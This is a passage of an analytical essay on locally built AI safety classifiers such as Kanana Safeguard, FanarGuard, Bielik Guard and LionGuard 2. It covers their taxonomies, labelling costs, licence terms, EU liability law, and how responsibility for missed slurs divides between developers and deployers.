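Kakao chose the categories itself, and professional labellers produced much of the data. It tested the models on its own Korean examples, sorted into four levels of difficulty. *Kanana Safeguard 8B* reports that the main model's F1 on this test was 94.6 per cent, higher than Llama Guard 3's, but a company's private test is weak evidence. Kakao sensibly warns users that "safe" means only that a message fits none of the listed categories.

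Korean idioms are a good reason to use local data, because some harmless ones contain words that sound dangerous. Marker-Inc-Korea, which built the later classifier *K-SafeGuard* on another Kakao model, gives the examples of "drug gimbap", a rice roll so tasty that it is addictive, and "murder smile", a charming smile. The company says guards block such phrases because they were trained on translated English data.

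FanarGuard (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025), from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, departs furthest from the developers' lists. It scores every answer from 1 to 5 on harmlessness and, separately, on alignment with Arab culture. An answer that recommends frog meat as a delicacy may be harmless but conflict with dietary norms. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter version as the safety filter for Qatar's Fanar language models.

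Fatehkia and colleagues chose the cultural topics by reading answers that users of Fanar's chat service had flagged as misaligned with Arab norms, then adding related subjects. The topics include polygamy, male guardianship, inheritance, apostasy and halal food. User complaints are a better starting point for a local taxonomy than another company's headings because they can expose harms that no existing list contains, but they represent only the people who complain. The team deliberately ignored differences between Arab communities, and their scoring guide gives the lowest mark to any answer that promotes views in conflict with core cultural or religious values. An Arab feminist who wants a frank discussion of inheritance law might object to the filter.

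A deployer also can't avoid the cultural rules by ignoring the second score. The labelling models' guide for harmlessness includes instructions to penalise disrespect for Arab culture and Islamic values, so both scores contain cultural judgements.

Three people rated 1,448 answers to test the cultural score. The largest FanarGuard filter differed from their mean rating by 0.79 points on average, about the same as the 0.80 by which each person differed from the mean of the other two. The comparison slightly favours the filter, because the mean of three ratings is a steadier target than the mean of two. On a measure of consistency where 1 is perfect, the people scored 0.64, the filter 0.54, and the large language models that had labelled its training data 0.38.

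Poland's Bielik Guard has the shortest list of harms: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Vulgarity is the main category missing from the developers' lists. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) leaves out disinformation and copyright because judging them takes facts or context that a short text doesn't supply. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 Polish texts, producing over 60,000 ratings.

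Instead of taking a majority vote, the team trained the classifier to predict *y*, the share of raters who put a text in a category, by minimising

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

This loss is lowest when the score *p* equals *y*, so if 66 per cent of volunteers call a post hateful, the ideal score is 0.66. A deployer can then choose what share of volunteers must object before it blocks a post, which is a good way to handle disagreement within a country. But the volunteers came largely through publicity around a Polish AI project, so they are unlikely to represent Poland as a whole.

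Wróbel and colleagues ran several guards on 3,000 randomly chosen Polish prompts and had people check every prompt that any guard flagged. They judged each guard by its own categories.

| Guard | Flagged | Correct | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard, smaller version | 85 | 66 | 19 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 |

The counts are calculated from the published rates. The reviewers judged Llama Guard 3 by Meta's categories, so its 279 false alarms are mistakes under Meta's policy and don't show that Poles reject that policy.

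Nobody checked the prompts that all the guards marked safe, so this test cannot measure recall. On another set, almost all of it crime-related prompts, the smaller Bielik Guard caught 55.7 per cent, down from 70.2 before the team adjusted it to raise fewer false alarms. A deployer worried about crime should lower its threshold or use the larger version, which caught 71.4 per cent.

### What remains inherited

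| Classifier | Who chose the categories | Who labelled the local data | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | GovTech | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models | OpenAI embeddings |
| Kanana Safeguard | Kakao, starting from MLCommons | Mostly Kakao's labellers, with some synthetic data | Kakao's own |
| FanarGuard | Qatari researchers, from user complaints | Qwen, Google and Cohere models | Mainly Google's Gemma |
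| Bielik Guard | Polish researchers | Polish volunteers | Polish text models |

The labels are probably the most serious dependence, because they determine what the classifier learns. GovTech gives three foreign models its rules and a glossary, uses them as policy-conditioned classifiers, and trains a small model, LionGuard 2, to copy their labels. If those models fail to apply part of the policy, as the guards tested earlier often did, LionGuard 2 will learn the same mistake. Discarding texts on which the models disagree makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes many of the borderline cases that local people would have to settle.

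GovTech's team reduced this risk by choosing models that matched its six human labellers. As a further check, local people could label a random sample of the discarded texts. If they mostly agree with each other where the models did not, those texts should go back into the training set with the human labels.

The embedding model makes the local classifier, in one respect, more dependent on a foreign company than the inherited one. LionGuard 2 works only with vectors from OpenAI's model, so if OpenAI changes or withdraws that model, GovTech has to retrain and retest the classifier. A deployer that has downloaded Llama Guard can keep running it whatever Meta does.

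An open embedding model would remove the problem, but the evidence on how much accuracy would be lost is poor. Qwen's open model scored 87.2 per cent on GovTech's own test set, ten points above OpenAI's, but only 61.4 on RabakBench's Singlish messages, where OpenAI's scored 88.1. The paper's figures for Qwen's model in Chinese, Malay and Tamil are identical to those for a Cohere model, which looks like a copying error. A deployer should repeat this comparison on its own messages before choosing a model.

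### The cost of building and upkeep

The table compares two of these projects with the retraining of Llama Guard 3 in *TWGuard*. The hours are based on half a minute per judgement, as in the earlier estimate for Taiwan.

| | Taiwan: retraining | LionGuard 2 | Bielik Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 16,267 | 26,207 | 6,885 in the full dataset |
| Human labelling | About 93 hours | A sample, to choose the labelling models | About 500 hours, by volunteers |
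| Training | One V100 GPU | A minute on an ordinary processor | Two hours on A100 GPUs |
| Classifier to run | 8 billion parameters | 0.85 million, plus OpenAI's embedding service | 0.1 or 0.5 billion |

At the 18 dollars an hour used earlier, Bielik Guard's ratings would have cost about 9,000 dollars, compared with 1,700 for the Taiwanese labels. Foo and Khoo paid 0.20 Singapore dollars per label, so having three people label all of LionGuard 2's training texts would cost about 15,700 Singapore dollars. A medium-sized company could afford any of these sums. A small classifier is also cheaper to run than Llama Guard 3, and on a busy service the savings could soon cover the cost of labelling.

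Staff and data are harder to obtain. Someone has to write the taxonomy, settle disputes about it, build test sets in every language and repeat the work as slang changes. When Kakao developed another model in the series, it spent more than 90 per cent of the time on data. Many deployers have neither of the data sources that GovTech and Fanar used. GovTech could collect forum comments because Singapore's copyright law allows their use for computational analysis, and Fanar's researchers had logs from a working chat service.

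Building a classifier therefore makes most sense for a government agency, a national research institute or a large platform, especially one that can share the result. Smaller deployers can use a national classifier if its licence allows it. Kakao's licence does, but GovTech released LionGuard 2's weights only for research and public-interest purposes, so a Singaporean bank may still have to adapt an inherited classifier.

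A deployer that builds its own classifier may still want to keep the inherited one for harms such as weapons and child exploitation, where local definitions differ least. To limit false alarms, the deployer should act on the inherited classifier's results only in those categories, and only after checking its error rate in them.

Retraining an inherited guard is probably the better first step for a language that embedding models represent poorly. On Tamil hate speech, Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 72.1 per cent without any local training, compared with 64.5 per cent for LionGuard 2.

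## Who is responsible for the errors of an inherited taxonomy

When a classifier misses a slur or blocks a harmless question, the developer can blame the deployer for choosing the wrong tool, and the deployer can blame the developer for building it badly. The licence usually settles the matter between the two companies in the developer's favour, but the people harmed by the error have not agreed to its terms.

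### What developers promise

The main open guard models come "as is", without any warranty that they suit a particular purpose. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), which covers Llama Guard 4, makes the deployer "solely responsible" for deciding whether using the model is appropriate. The same phrase appears in Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), NVIDIA's Open Model License (2025), and Apache 2.0, the standard open-source licence that OpenAI and the Qwen Team chose.

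The licences differ more on who pays if someone sues. Meta and NVIDIA require the deployer to indemnify them against any third-party claim over the deployer's use of the model. If a user sued Meta because a chatbot screened by Llama Guard 4 had repeated a threat, the deployer would have to pay, even if the mistake came from Meta's training data. Google's terms contain no such duty, and Apache 2.0 imposes one only on a deployer that offers its own customers a warranty.

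| Guard model | Languages, according to the developer | Licence | General duty to indemnify the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | English and seven others | Llama 4 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Chat scores in 14 languages, none for classification | Apache 2.0 | No |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 languages and dialects | Apache 2.0 | No |
| ShieldGemma | English | Gemma terms | No |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | Nine languages | NVIDIA and Llama 3.1 | Yes |

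Some developers state their classifiers' language limits plainly. ShieldGemma is available in English only, and Google's *Model Page* warns that it is "highly sensitive" to how the deployer words a rule. For prompts with images, Meta says that the text should be in English because it optimised Llama Guard 4 for English, and it expects deployers to test any other language themselves. Meta's model card, reposted in project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, gives a recall of 69 per cent on English answers and an average of 43 per cent across French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. A deployer in Bangkok cannot tell from that average how well the classifier works in Thai.

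OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that its multilingual test, which measured how gpt-oss-safeguard answers exam questions in a chat, does not directly assess classification under a policy. In OpenAI's test of classification under several policies at once, the larger version of the model got every label right for only 46.3 per cent of items, compared with 52.2 per cent for OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner.

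The Qwen Team makes the boldest claim, promising "robust performance" in 119 languages and dialects in a model card that lists no limitations. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Chinese and English make up 48.5 per cent of the training data, and all the languages outside the thirteen largest share the last 5.6 per cent, or about 67,000 examples. The team translated its data into only 15 additional languages, so around a hundred of the 119 probably had no safety examples. The smallest Qwen3Guard model had 1.3 million downloads in one month, which suggests that many deployers rely on a claim that has little evidence.

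### When adaptation counts as weakening a guardrail

Several changes a local deployer might want, such as deleting a category or raising a threshold, make a classifier flag less content. Some licences forbid deployers from weakening safety measures, but their drafters do not seem to have considered models that are themselves safety measures.

Under NVIDIA's October 2025 licence, a deployer loses its rights if it disables or reduces the effectiveness of a "safety guardrail or associated safety guardrail hyperparameter" in the model without a "substantially similar" replacement that suits its use. A classifier's threshold fits the word "hyperparameter" fairly well. A Taiwanese company could probably delete the category "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy" from NVIDIA's list to stop false alarms without losing its licence, although a literal reading suggests otherwise. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*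 (2025) states that the category list is not fixed and may include new hazards. A local definition of harm also arguably suits local use, as the licence requires of a replacement.

The clause has become milder over time. An earlier version of the licence, from April 2025, made no exception for replacements. The newer Open Model Agreement (NVIDIA, 2026) has no guardrail clause, although it keeps the indemnity. A deployer therefore has to check which agreement came with its model, and often there is more than one. For example, NVIDIA's small guard for custom policies is subject to both NVIDIA's licence and Google's Gemma terms (NVIDIA, *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b*).

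Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans using Llama 4 to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Ordinary adaptation is presumably allowed, since Meta's documentation explains how to customise the categories. The policy also requires deployers to disclose to users "any known dangers" of their systems, which slightly discourages testing. A deployer that tests the classifier in Swahili and finds that it misses most hate speech arguably has a danger to disclose, while one that never tests has nothing to report.

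The policy also withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from any company whose principal place of business is in the EU. Llama Guard 4 reads images as well as text, so the restriction appears to cover it, although neither the policy nor Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* mentions it. If it does, a firm in Berlin would have to use the text-only Llama Guard 3 or another developer's model, while a firm in Nairobi could sell customers in Berlin a service that contains Llama Guard 4.

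### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its heaviest duties on the provider, the organisation that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. A company that builds a downloaded guard model into a chatbot and offers the chatbot under its own name is the provider of that chatbot.

Most of these duties apply only to high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. An ordinary customer service chatbot is not high-risk, no matter what its filter misses. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

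Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that deploys someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. The same happens if it uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. For example, a German employer might buy a tool for interviewing job applicants and retrain its filter on local examples. The employer takes over the seller's responsibilities if the seller did not foresee that change in its safety assessment and the change affects whether the tool meets the Act's requirements.

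The same article requires anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will get. A company with an inherited classifier needs such an agreement, but suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The Act only encourages them to publish model cards. The Qwen Team, which uses an Apache licence, therefore probably owes a German employer nothing. Meta has a weaker claim to the exemption, because Llama licences require a separate agreement from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The European Commission treats such limits as incompatible with an open-source licence in its guidelines of July 2025.

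It is unclear whether a guard model counts as a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text, images or video, unless it can do only a narrow task. Training Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which Meta built Llama Guard 3, took about 7 × 10^23 operations by the usual estimate (6 × 8 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens). But Llama Guard 3 only classifies content, so the exception for narrow models would probably apply.

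gpt-oss-safeguard is a harder case. In OpenAI's exam test, the larger version averaged 80.9 per cent across 14 languages at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 81.3 per cent for the general model it came from. It can evidently still do many tasks, even though OpenAI recommends it for only one. If it counts as general-purpose, OpenAI would lose the exemption for open-source components described above, and so would have to give information to anyone who builds the model into a high-risk system.

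Deployers who retrain a guard model are unlikely to count as providers under the rules on general-purpose models. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For Llama Guard 3, that threshold would be about 2.4 × 10^23 operations. If the Taiwanese training examples averaged 500 tokens each, retraining on all 16,267 took about 4 × 10^17 operations, roughly 1/600,000 of the threshold. A deployer can therefore radically change what a classifier treats as harm without becoming its provider, because the amount of computing used is a poor measure of that kind of change.

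### Product liability from December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that anyone was careless.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the original author, is liable for its defects. A company that sells a chatbot containing a volunteer's classifier is therefore liable for the classifier's defects.

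The exemption is less certain for a guard model from NVIDIA or Google, because a company can give software away to help sell something else. Courts will have to decide whether that makes the release commercial. If it does, the developer of a defective component can be liable alongside the company that sold the chatbot, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. The "as is" clause does not protect the developer from the victim's claim, because no contract can limit the victim's rights. After paying the victim, NVIDIA could still recover the money from the chatbot company, provided that a court enforced the indemnity and the company had not gone bankrupt.

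Whether a product is defective depends partly on its intended users. Courts must consider those users' specific needs, which should help a plaintiff who shows that a company sold Turkish speakers a chatbot with a filter that worked only in German. A model card marked "English only" would be strong evidence against a company that ignored it.

Few errors in a local taxonomy will lead to a successful claim, however. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Neither discrimination nor the insult of reading a slur qualifies by itself. A claim is more likely if the classifier misses a request for suicide methods than if it misses an insult, and wrongly blocking a question about politics hardly ever causes damage that the directive covers. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's words count as part of the product, because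 the directive excludes mere information.

### Regulators outside the EU

Under China's Interim Measures on generative AI of August 2023, any company that offers a service to the public is responsible for the content as if it had produced it, even when it uses another company's model. The content must uphold "core socialist values". A technical document of February 2024 sets out a test for this. The company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and at most 5 per cent of the second. The second threshold limits false positives, which no licence or model card for a Western guard model does.

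Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (2024) suggests dividing responsibility according to how much control each party has, as cloud computing companies and their customers already do. It also asks developers to publish something like a food label for each model. A deployer can cite the framework when negotiating with a developer, but Meta and Alibaba don't negotiate with people who download their free weights.

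A Kenyan regulator has tried to hold Facebook to local norms on hate speech. In July 2022, shortly before a general election, the campaign group Global Witness and the law organisation Foxglove reported that Facebook had approved test advertisements containing hate speech in English and Swahili. Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission, which polices ethnic hatred, gave Facebook seven days to comply with Kenyan law or face suspension. Government ministers then said they would not shut the site down, and the deadline passed without a suspension.

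Meta owned both the platform and its filters, so nobody could argue about who was responsible. When the two roles belong to different companies, regulators tend to go to the deployer first. In October 2023 the British data protection authority threatened to stop Snapchat's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, because Snap had apparently not assessed the risks to children properly. The authority addressed its notice to Snap and closed the case the following year, after Snap produced a better assessment. This approach makes practical sense because the deployer has the local users and can switch the service off.

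### One missed slur and three theories of responsibility

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the term "ownership without liability" for software companies' habit of keeping the rights to their products while disclaiming responsibility for the consequences. Developers of guard models also disclaim responsibility, but they give away most of the rights. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) add that each company can see only part of the chain, a limit they call the accountability horizon. A developer usually cannot see who has downloaded its classifier, and a deployer cannot see who labelled the data.

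Responsibility could plausibly be divided by control, by knowledge or by capacity, and these can give different answers for the same error. In Swahili, *madoadoa* means spots or stains. In Kenya it is also a slur for people of other ethnic groups who live in a region the speaker claims as his own, and politicians used it before the violence of 2007 and 2008, in which more than 1,100 people died. Suppose a company in Nairobi uses Llama Guard 4 to filter its Swahili chatbot. A user asks for a campaign message about cleaning the *madoadoa* out of the village, and the classifier passes the request as if the word meant only stains.

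The deployer had control over which classifier it used, had access to real messages and could easily have tested the classifier. A classifier that catches 70 per cent of messages with the slur has less than a 3 per cent chance of catching ten out of ten, so testing it on ten invented messages would probably have exposed a serious gap. The company could then have written a rule about the word or sent every message containing it to a person for review.

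The usual reply is that deployers have less control than it seems. Lowering the threshold will not help if the classifier scores the slur about the same as remarks about laundry, and classifiers do not always follow an edited policy. This is a good defence for a deployer whose new rule unexpectedly failed, but not for one that never looked for the problem, because a word list outside the classifier can catch the slur whatever the classifier has learned. The list will also flag people writing about stained shirts, so a person or a second model should review its matches.

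Only Meta knows which examples it used in training and how its annotators labelled them. If the data contained no Kenyan hate speech, Meta could have found that out by checking, and known that the classifier would probably miss it. A deployer without access to that information can test only for the failures it thinks of.

Almost every adult in Nairobi knows the word *madoadoa*, which a developer in California could not be expected to know. The Kenyan commission put it on a public list of hate terms in April 2022, so the deployer could hardly claim not to have known. Meta had also warned that deployers were responsible for other languages. The case for blaming the developer would be much stronger against the Qwen Team, which advertises Swahili among its 119 languages and gives no such warning. A small company would be naive to believe that claim, but the Qwen Team would have encouraged the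 mistake.

The political philosopher David Miller, in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), considers the view that responsibility depends on capacity, so the duty to put something right belongs to whoever can best do so. A start-up with four employees cannot retrain a classifier with 12 billion parameters every time slang changes. Meta could add Kenyan examples to its next version, which would help every deployer in the country at once.

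Miller objects that assigning responsibility by capacity alone ignores how the problem arose. Doing so would make Meta responsible for slang in every country, including those where it never recommended the classifier, simply because it is rich. It might also persuade companies to stop releasing guard models, which would leave small deployers worse off. And a developer that corrects every local definition of harm also gets to decide what those definitions are, which many deployers wanted to escape.

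For *madoadoa*, control and local knowledge both point to the deployer, and the repair is cheap enough that lack of capacity is no excuse. I would expect most reasonable people to agree on that. They would probably judge other errors differently:

| Error | Who should answer for it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A notorious local slur in a language that the developer does not claim to support | Deployer | It knew the word and could have tested it |
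| A plain death threat in a language that the developer lists as supported | Developer, and also the deployer if it never tested | The developer made the claim |
| A message that the classifier still flags after the deployer has deleted the category, as the instructions allow | Developer, until the deployer finds out | Only the developer could train the model to read the list |
| A new slur that appeared last week | Nobody at first, then the deployer | No one could have known, but the deployer sees the traffic |
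| A political question that a badly worded local rule blocks | Deployer | It wrote the rule |

Responsibility for an error can shift over time. Once users have complained about it, the deployer knows about it and has to act, whoever caused it. If the deployer reports the error to the developer and the developer repeats it in the next version, the developer can no longer claim that it didn't know.

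Dividing responsibility on paper does not guarantee that anyone will do the work. In *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that many saw ethical problems as belonging to an earlier or later stage of production. Building software from interchangeable parts encourages this, because each team has to understand only its own part. A guard model is an extreme example, because the engineers who download it may feel that they have dealt with safety, while those who made it may feel that safety depends on how people use it.

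### Who may set the local rules

The deployer may be responsible for the local definition of harm, but that does not entitle it to impose whatever definition it likes. Someone still has to choose one, and the candidates include the company, its users, the government and the developer.

The best argument for local control is that a classifier made elsewhere already enforces somebody's norms, and the people under it can neither vote on those norms nor complain effectively. In 2022 the consultancy BSR, at Meta's request, examined the company's moderation during the 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza. It found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Nobody seems to have intended this, but Palestinians lost posts because of a decision about which tool to build. Local reviewers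 would probably have noticed the problem much sooner. Qwen3Guard's false alarms over Taiwanese politics are a smaller example of the same problem.

The best argument against deferring to local definitions of harm is that whoever is in charge locally often sets them. Under Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023, a person who promotes homosexuality can go to prison for up to twenty years. A Ugandan taxonomy that followed the law would label advice for a frightened gay teenager as harmful, and might well leave hatred of gay people unlabeled. A majority of Ugandans may approve, but that would not help the teenager. In July 2025 a court in Ankara also applied local law when it blocked some posts by xAI's chatbot Grok for insulting the Turkish president.

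A body with an honourable purpose can still list too much. The Kenyan list that included *madoadoa* also included *hatupangwingwi*, roughly "nobody will tell us what to do". The phrase came from a popular song and was a campaign slogan of William Ruto, who won the election that August. A deployer that copied the whole list into its policy would have protected minorities from a dangerous slur but also silenced supporters of a leading candidate.

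Policy-conditioned classifiers make this problem worse. OpenAI says that the company using gpt-oss-safeguard always decides what policy to apply, and gives cheating in video games and fake product reviews as examples, but a company could just as easily write a rule against criticising the president. OpenAI has no practical way to prevent that use once someone has downloaded the weights. Google reserves a right to restrict uses of Gemma that break its terms, "remotely or otherwise", but it is hard to see how it could do this on a server with no network connection.

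International human rights law is the most promising source of limits set by neither the developer nor the local government. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a restriction on speech must have a basis in law, serve one of a few legitimate aims and be necessary for that aim. In its General Comment 34 of 2011, the UN Human Rights Committee accepted that morals differ between societies, but held that a restriction to protect morals cannot rest on one tradition alone. It also held that even heads of state may legitimately be criticized, and expressed concern about laws against insulting the monarch. Kenya's ban on ethnic incitement would easily pass this test, but Uganda's ban on "promotion" would fail, and Thailand's law on the monarchy probably would too.

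Uganda, Thailand and Turkey have all ratified the covenant, but governments that break these standards will still object that foreigners wrote them. A more serious objection is that the covenant binds states, not companies. A company in Bangkok has to obey Thai law or leave the market, even when that law conflicts with a UN committee's standards.

A deployer bound by a law against insulting the monarchy can still obey it narrowly, by blocking insults and allowing criticism, instead of blocking the whole subject to be safe. It can also keep a separate list of what is illegal and tell users when the law is the reason for a block. This separation matters when choosing a method, because a rule in the policy text stays visible and a later government or owner can delete it. Training the rule into the weights hides it from everyone, including the deployer's future staff, and sharing the classifier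 then spreads the rule to countries that never passed the law.

Within those limits, the people a rule is most likely to harm should have a say in it, and they are rarely the majority. A panel of twenty Kenyans chosen at random might not include anyone from a group that *madoadoa* targets in a particular region. A deployer should deliberately recruit people from such groups, publish its rules and give users a way to appeal. These steps give people more influence over the deployer's taxonomy than they have over Meta's, but they don't make it democratic.

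### What disclosure would change

Developers could publish information that a deployer cannot find out alone: the instructions they gave to annotators, the number of examples and the error rate for each language and category, and the test messages used to measure those error rates. Each disclosure would give the deployer more knowledge and so shift some responsibility for errors from the developer to the deployer.

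An average score is of little use without knowing the test set behind it. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4 compares it with Llama Guard 3, and the comparison implies that the older classifier had a recall of about 65 per cent and a false positive rate of about 14 per cent on English answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* had reported 93 and 4 per cent for Llama Guard 3. Both sets of figures come from Meta's internal tests and may well be accurate, since the later test gives every category equal weight and is perhaps harder. But a deployer who had seen only the earlier figures would have expected the classifier to miss 7 per cent of unsafe answers, when it could easily have missed 35 per cent.

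General transparency about training data would not help much either. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta full marks for disclosing how it acquires data, because Meta says that it uses public datasets, web crawling, licences and its own products. A Kenyan deployer cannot learn anything about hate speech from that list.

NVIDIA comes closest to giving deployers what they need, because the dataset behind its multilingual guard is public. The company in Nairobi could search it for *madoadoa* in a few seconds, without a GPU, and see whether the word occurs and how it is labeled. If the word never occurs, the company needs examples. If it occurs as a safe word for stains, the classifier may have wrongly learned to treat the word as safe. NVIDIA could also fairly hold a deployer who did not search the dataset solely responsible for the resulting errors.

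Developers have reasons to keep some of this private. A detailed list of what a classifier misses would help people evade it, and some training messages contain personal information or material that is illegal to share, such as child sexual abuse material. These are good reasons to withhold particular examples, but much weaker reasons to withhold the annotators' instructions or a table that reports Thai and Hindi results separately. Secrecy about these mainly hinders honest deployers, because anyone who wants to evade the classifier in Thai can download it and test what gets through.
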